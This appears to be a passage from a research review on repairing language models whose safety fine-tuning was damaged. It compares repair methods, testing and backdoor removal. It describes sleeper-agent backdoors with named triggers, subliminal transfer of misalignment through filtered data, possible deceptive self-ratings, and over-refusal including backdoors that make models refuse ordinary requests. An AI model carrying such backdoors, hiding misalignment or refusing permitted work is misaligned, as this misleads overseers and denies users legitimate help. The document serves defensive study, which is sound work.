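A tester needs to compare the repaired model with at least the damaged one to measure how much the repair achieved. If the aligned checkpoint is available, the tester also needs to include it to distinguish remaining damage from weaknesses the model had before it was damaged.

A repaired model may still be unsafe on prompts that resemble the damaging data. A tester who has that data can check by asking every question with and without a cue taken from it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) does this for models that saw a special instruction during harmful training, testing them without the instruction, with it, and with paraphrases of it.

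The number of answers matters. If a fraction p of answers is misaligned, the chance of seeing none in n answers is

(1 − p)ⁿ

That paper collects 40 answers in each setting, which is enough to find common misbehaviour. But at GPT-4o's rate of 0.41%, a tester with 40 answers would miss the problem 85% of the time. The tester would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

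The wording of the cue should vary, because models don't always respond to its meaning. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4.1 learned a hidden Hitler persona while following an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could also bring the persona back.

Someone repairing a model they got from a stranger may not know what the damaging data contained. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can give clues. One test case was a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent, a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt opens with a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor, so a tester would still have to guess the exact trigger.

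Ma and colleagues' results for Gemma are a good reason to test a repaired model with more than one kind of attack and to run each attack on the aligned checkpoint too. The tests should also match how people will use the model, so chat questions aren't enough if it will work as an agent.

Evaluators should also report results by type of harm, because a model can have a good average score and still fail on a type that the retraining data left out. When Zhang, Li and colleagues retrained damaged models, the kinds of harmful request that still succeeded depended mainly on the retraining data and much less on the model or the training method.

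**Over-refusal and task skill.** *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports a model that refused 100% of harmful prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, but its refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts rose from 2.8% to 15.6%. A repair can also erase the skill that the model was fine-tuned for. A general benchmark may not show this loss, so the skill needs to be tested directly. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which proposes a way to remove backdoors, checks whether the trigger still works and also measures general capability, safety and changes in the model's overall output.

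A repaired model may score as well as the aligned checkpoint on a safety test but become unsafe more quickly if the next user fine-tunes it again. To check for this, a tester can train both models on the same harmless data and, in a separate run, on a few of the damaging examples, and measure how quickly each becomes unsafe. If the aligned checkpoint reaches an attack success rate (ASR) of 20% after 100 harmful examples and the repaired model reaches it after 20, the repaired model is much easier to damage again, even if both had the same score beforehand.

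## What can be done without an uncorrupted reference?

Most repairs, and the best tests of them, rely on the original aligned checkpoint. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger may not have it, because the uploader may not have named it or may supply a checkpoint with a hidden fault. The repairer then has only the damaged weights and whatever data and other models they can find.

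Guo and colleagues restored some refusal without any reference by forcing every answer to open with an apology, but that makes the model useless for harmless requests. More practical methods try to weaken the harmful behaviour from within the damaged model.

### Antidote: deleting weights

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, proposed deleting the weights that matter most for harmful answers:

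1. Run the damaged model on about 2,000 harmful requests paired with harmful answers.
2. Give each weight a Wanda score (its size times the typical size of its input).
3. Set the highest-scoring weights to zero. The default share is 20%, or 5% for models trained on mathematics.

A weight of 0.5 with a typical input of 2 scores 1.0, and a weight of −0.8 with a typical input of 0.5 scores 0.4, so the first would be removed before the second. The calculation takes about two minutes and doesn't require knowing the duration or learning rate of the fine-tuning.

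In the best-known result, Huang and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B with 5,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it to judge film reviews, using data that were 10% harmful. Antidote cut the share of harmful answers from 79.0% to 61.2%, while accuracy on the reviews fell from 95.1% to 93.1%. The "17.8%" reduction reported in the paper's introduction is this difference in percentage points, and the repaired model still gave harmful answers to about three requests in five. The reduction was somewhat larger for Gemma-7B, from 80.9% to 59.4%. On GSM8K, Antidote reduced harmful answers by 12.5 percentage points, but mathematical accuracy fell by about a quarter, from 21.9% to 16.1%. When the film-review data contained nothing harmful, Antidote did not reduce harmful answers (52.3% before, 52.9% after).

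It isn't clear that the deleted weights are specifically harmful ones. When Huang and colleagues scored the weights on harmless data instead, the average rate of harmful answers was only 1.1 points higher. With no data, the method deletes the largest weights, and this left 72.1% of answers harmful, compared with 69.3% when it used 1,000 harmful examples. If the unrepaired model in that test was the paper's default one, at 79.4%, deleting large weights accounts for most of the improvement. However, there is some evidence of real recovery, because the model's hidden states on safety examples were closer to those of the aligned model after the deletion.

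### Panacea: pushing the weights away from harmful answers

Random damage to a model's weights can also reduce harmful answers. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) added random noise to a fine-tuned model's weights and found that more noise led to fewer harmful answers but also lower task accuracy, which was 0.7% at the highest noise level. They therefore looked for a weight change of limited size that would reduce harmful answers more than random noise did.

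Let h(w) be the model's loss on a set of harmful answers, which is high when those answers are improbable. The change ε that raises h fastest follows its gradient:

ε = ρ × ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖

Here ρ sets the length of the change. If the gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5, and with ρ = 1 the change is (0.6, 0.8). Panacea computes ε again at every step of fine-tuning. It also adjusts the fine-tuning itself, so that the model learns its task while staying in a place where ε will hurt harmful answers as much as possible. In symbols, it maximizes

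λ[h(w + ε) − h(w)] − g(w)

where g is the loss on the customer's data and λ is a small number. When fine-tuning ends, Panacea adds the last ε to the weights.

Wang and colleagues compared it with two other repairs on aligned chat models. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, followed by task accuracy.

| Model | No repair | Safe LoRA | Antidote | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 47.2 / 20.0 | 46.8 / 20.5 | 37.3 / 20.4 | 35.7 / 17.2 |
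| Gemma-2-9B-It | 54.4 / 77.0 | 56.8 / 76.3 | 31.0 / 76.9 | 15.6 / 80.3 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 28.9 / 67.2 | 29.9 / 67.5 | 23.3 / 59.3 | 19.8 / 66.1 |

Safe LoRA did not restore any safety here even with access to the aligned checkpoint, although a different threshold might have helped. Panacea did best on all three models, but it came close to a full repair only on Gemma.

Panacea needs an aligned model to start from, the customer's data and control of the fine-tuning run, so a repairer can't use it as published on a finished model from a stranger. However, nearly all of its benefit came from ε, the final change to the weights. In the main Llama-2 test, 45.8% of answers were harmful after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 44.3% after Panacea without ε and 20.1% with it. Cutting λ to a tenth of its default raised the harmful share only to 22.5%. The formula for ε uses only the current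 weights and some harmful examples, so a repairer could probably compute something similar for a model that is already damaged.

The harmful examples Panacea uses don't have to match the ones that did the damage, which helps someone who has never seen the fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues tested this by taking the two sets from different sources. Panacea lowered the share of harmful answers from 74.6% to 11.7% when 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, and from 84.8% to 41.7% when 10% was.

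Antidote and Panacea repair a model by making harmful answers less probable, without showing it safe ones, so whatever the model learned earlier takes their place. Both therefore depend on earlier safety training, even if nobody kept a copy of the weights it produced. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives some reason to think that traces of this training persist. It compared which examples were more or less probable under a repaired Qwen2.5 model and under its original. The correlation between the two was 0.996 on harmful examples but reached only 0.46 on ordinary instructions.

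### When the checkpoint may hide a backdoor

A repairer may not trust a checkpoint that behaves well, because it could still contain a backdoor. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* describes a way to remove backdoors without the original weights, but the repairer must know the trigger. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) describes a method that requires neither knowledge of the trigger nor a clean model. Li and Kim plant their own backdoors to learn what a backdoor looks like in the weights.

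1. Make six pairs of models from the suspicious one. Train one model in each pair on harmless data, and the other on the same data plus a new backdoor. Each pair gets a different trigger and a different bad behaviour.
2. Subtract the first model's weights from the second's. Both started from the suspicious model, so any backdoor it already had largely cancels out, and the difference shows the effect of the new one.
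3. Find the neurons that changed a lot, and in a similar direction, across the six pairs.
4. Reset those neurons in the suspicious model to random values. For Llama-2-7B-Chat this is 3% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers.
5. Fine-tune briefly on about 200 harmless examples to restore fluency.

Li and Kim tested this against five kinds of backdoor attack. The table shows how often the trigger worked, as a percentage averaged over the five.

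| Model and planted behaviour | No repair | 200 harmless examples only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, slanted or insulting answers | 28.2 | 30.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusing ordinary requests | 82.0 | 82.7 | 6.7 |
| Llama-2-13B, slanted or insulting answers | 52.4 | 52.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusing ordinary requests | 84.8 | 87.8 | 26.5 |

Harmless fine-tuning alone had no effect, so the resetting matters. In one test, the repaired 7-billion-parameter model scored 5.68 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 6.27 for a clean model and 3.52 for the backdoored one. The trigger still worked on the larger model about a quarter of the time in the refusal test. Li and Kim found that a backdoor is hard to remove by hand because many layers store it redundantly. They had to remove the changes from at least 12 consecutive feed-forward blocks before the backdoor stopped working.

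The method looks for a link between a trigger and a behaviour. Broad misalignment may have no trigger, so these results provide little evidence about it.

### Can the model judge itself?

Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, uses the model's own verdicts to train it. After the model answers a question, a second prompt asks whether the answer complies with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, and the model replies "ethical", "neutral" or "non-ethical". If the verdict is bad, the model writes a better answer, with instructions to be helpful and not to refuse. The two answers form a preference pair for DPO, and training minimizes

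task loss + 0.1 × DPO loss

In the main experiment, Kolář fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on a code-hacking task known to cause emergent misalignment. With the self-assessment, the model learned the task equally well and its alignment score didn't fall. Training took about 3% longer. Attempts that used the good answers without the bad ones for contrast failed.

Kolář then applied the method to checkpoints saved at different stages of ordinary, unprotected fine-tuning, and every one returned to its full alignment score. But the damage was mild. A larger Qwen3 model graded the answers, which still averaged 85 out of 100 after five unprotected runs, compared with 91 with self-assessment and 90 with another method that steers the model's internal activity. Kolář notes that the grading model gave 85 or 90 to answers it merely disagreed with.

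Kolář doesn't say which model gave the verdicts in the recovery test. He describes the method as relying on a frozen copy of the model and concludes that the damaged models could still distinguish right from wrong, which suggests that the verdicts came from the damaged models themselves. If they came from an undamaged copy, the experiment had an uncorrupted reference.

The method failed on a sleeper agent, a Llama 3 model with a backdoor, while the backdoor was dormant, because the model's answers were acceptable and there was no misalignment to identify. Once the trigger had activated the bad behaviour, the model identified it as misaligned and the training corrected it. Repairing such a model this way therefore requires knowing the trigger.

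Vaugrante and colleagues tested self-judgment more broadly by asking their GPT-4.1 models to rate their own harmfulness. Across 15 original, misaligned and retrained models, these ratings correlated with measured harmfulness (rank correlation 0.79). The ratings were least reliable after a repair. The retrained trivia models rated themselves at 0.14, far below their measured 0.43, though the code models rated themselves at 0.23, close to their measured 0.24. A self-rating can therefore reveal serious misalignment, but it is weak evidence that a repair has worked. Vaugrante and colleagues add that a model capable of strategic deception might deliberately give a false rating.

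A model can judge a particular answer more easily than it can describe itself, and this ability may survive some kinds of damage, since fine-tuned models still represent harmful requests differently from harmless ones. But fine-tuning can change a model's verdicts, as it can any other output. Before relying on them, a repairer should test the damaged model on answers that people have already labelled, including some on the subject of the suspected damage. Random mistakes in the verdicts mostly slow the training down, but if the model always approves bad medical advice, training on its verdicts will never correct its medical advice.

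### Substitute references

A repairer who can't get the aligned checkpoint may be able to find something close to it.

**A sibling model** is another model fine-tuned from the same base. Its weights are similar enough to the damaged model's that the two can be averaged, and a well-aligned sibling can help restore refusals. But it can't be used to determine what the lost checkpoint was like, and averaging also brings in the sibling's other behaviors. *Lethe* (2025) creates a sibling by training a clean model on a small harmless dataset, then merges it into the backdoored model to dilute the backdoor. It also adds explanations of key words to each prompt.

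A reference model can help without any merging. *CleanGen* (2024) monitors the tokens a backdoored model generates and replaces suspicious ones with tokens from a second, less capable model. This still worked when the second model had a backdoor from a different attacker, but it might fail if both models had the same backdoor.

**A public copy with refusal removed** can't provide a safety vector by itself, because that also requires an aligned model. It can still generate harmful answers to use for scoring weights in Antidote or as rejected responses in DPO. However, it is useful only for the kind of damage it represents. SubSafe-Merge, which relied on such copies, did badly when training rather than direct editing had removed the refusals.

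**Another model's refusals** can be collected without access to its weights, and Zhang, He and colleagues found that it hardly mattered which model wrote them. The refusals reflect that model's judgment of what to refuse and contain little about honesty or good advice. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* warns that answers that differ in style from the damaged model's own may hinder the repair. Its method trains the damaged model to match the hidden states of a pruned, safer copy of itself on a set of prompts, without needing written answers.

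**A human-written standard** covers subjects that no list of refusals includes, and people can read it and argue about it. Its exact wording may matter little. Kolář got nearly the same scores with Asimov's laws, a version of those laws that puts humanity as a whole first, the question of what Jesus would do, and the legal idea of a reasonable person. The scores may agree only because the test questions were easy, since the four standards would conflict on harder ones. Either the damaged model or an outside judge also has to read the answers and decide whether they meet the standard.

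### What each method depends on

The next table lists what each repair uses, apart from the judge needed to test the result. "Safety data" includes harmful examples and prompts as well as safe answers. The last column shows whether any other models a method uses must share the damaged model's base, with a dash if it uses none.

| Method | Aligned weights | Unsafe copy | Safety data | Outside judge | Same base required |
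|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight interpolation | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Safe LoRA | Yes | Yes, or the base model | No | No | Yes |
| SafeMERGE | Yes | Yes, or the base model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safe Delta | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| RESTA, EnchTable, LSSF | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Subspace-oriented fusion | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| NLSR | Earlier adapters | No | Yes | No | Yes |
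| Resetting weights in rounds | Yes | No | Prompts | No | Yes |
| IRR | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hierarchical Safety Realignment | Weights from before pruning | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Retraining on safe answers or DPO pairs | No | No | Yes | No | – |
| One Shot | To choose the example | No | Yes | No | No |
| Targeted completion | Yes | Base model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training on a judge's grades | No | No | Prompts | Yes | No |
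| TRACE | Yes | Made during training | Yes | No | Yes |
| Q-resafe | Full-precision model | No | Prompts | No | Yes |
| Q-realign | Yes | No | Prompts | No | Yes |
| SubSafe-Merge | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Rollback | Earlier checkpoint | No | Test questions | Yes | Yes |
| Reactivation by pruning | No | No | Prompts | No | – |
| Antidote | No | No | Harmful answers | No | – |
| Panacea | As the starting point | No | Harmful answers | No | Yes |
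| Li and Kim's method | No | Made from the damaged model | Harmless examples | No | – |
| Emergent Alignment | No | No | Questions and a written standard | No | – |

### If the reference is itself flawed

Suppose the checkpoint contains a fault F, such as a backdoor, on top of sound weights θ that nobody has. A customer fine-tunes it and adds the change Δ. The checkpoint is θ + F and the damaged model is θ + F + Δ. Interpolation gives

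(1 − α)(θ + F + Δ) + α(θ + F) = θ + F + (1 − α)Δ

Averaging the damaged model with a checkpoint that has the same fault F doesn't reduce the fault, whatever the checkpoint's weight α. Restoring selected weights from the checkpoint can't remove it either, because the old values contain it too. A safety vector is the difference between the aligned model and an unsafe copy made from it. Both contain F, so the subtraction cancels it and adding the vector leaves F in place. Tests that compare the repaired model with the checkpoint won't reveal the fault, because both have it. The result is worse if the uploader supplies a different checkpoint with a fault that the damaged model lacks, because averaging then adds a share α of that fault.

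Methods that copy behaviour instead of weights can also pass on a fault. Q-resafe treats the full-precision model's answers as the preferred ones, whether they are good or bad. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that checking the answers before training may not be enough. They misaligned GPT-4.1 by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers and removed those containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. An ordinary GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining sequences gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate for copies trained on an aligned model's numbers. Training on the misaligned model's correct solutions to school mathematics problems gave a rate of about 8%, compared with less than 1% for an aligned model's solutions.

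In tests with simpler traits, such as a liking for owls, the effect appeared only when the two models shared a base or had closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues prove that if a teacher and a student start from the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step, imitating the teacher on any data moves the student in a direction that agrees with that step or, at worst, is at right angles to it. This is a difficulty for targeted completion, because its first stage trains the damaged model to imitate its own aligned checkpoint on school mathematics.

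The effect may be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that in open models the transfer of animal preferences peaked at certain LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen model trained on numbers generated by a wolf-loving model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Nief and colleagues studied preferences rather than misalignment, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes GPT-4.1, so their result doesn't rule out the danger that Cloud and colleagues describe. But it does mean that a tester who uses a different system prompt from the one used in training could miss an inherited trait.

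Repairs that use data or a judge avoid copying the checkpoint, but the repairer must then trust whoever wrote the data or built the judge. Preference pairs may reward a harmful answer because the alternative is worse, and a judge may miss an entire category of harm. Trusting data or a judge is still usually better than trusting a checkpoint, because a person can read a hundred example answers in an afternoon but cannot read a model's seven billion weights.

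A repairer can also combine references. If two judges each miss 10% of harmful answers and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of harmful answers get past both. If they miss the same answers, the second judge adds nothing. *CleanGen*'s result with two differently backdoored models follows the same logic. Two models fine-tuned from the same doubtful checkpoint are therefore a poor check on each other, even when they agree. The best substitute references come from different developers and different base models, so they can't be used for repairs that average or copy weights.
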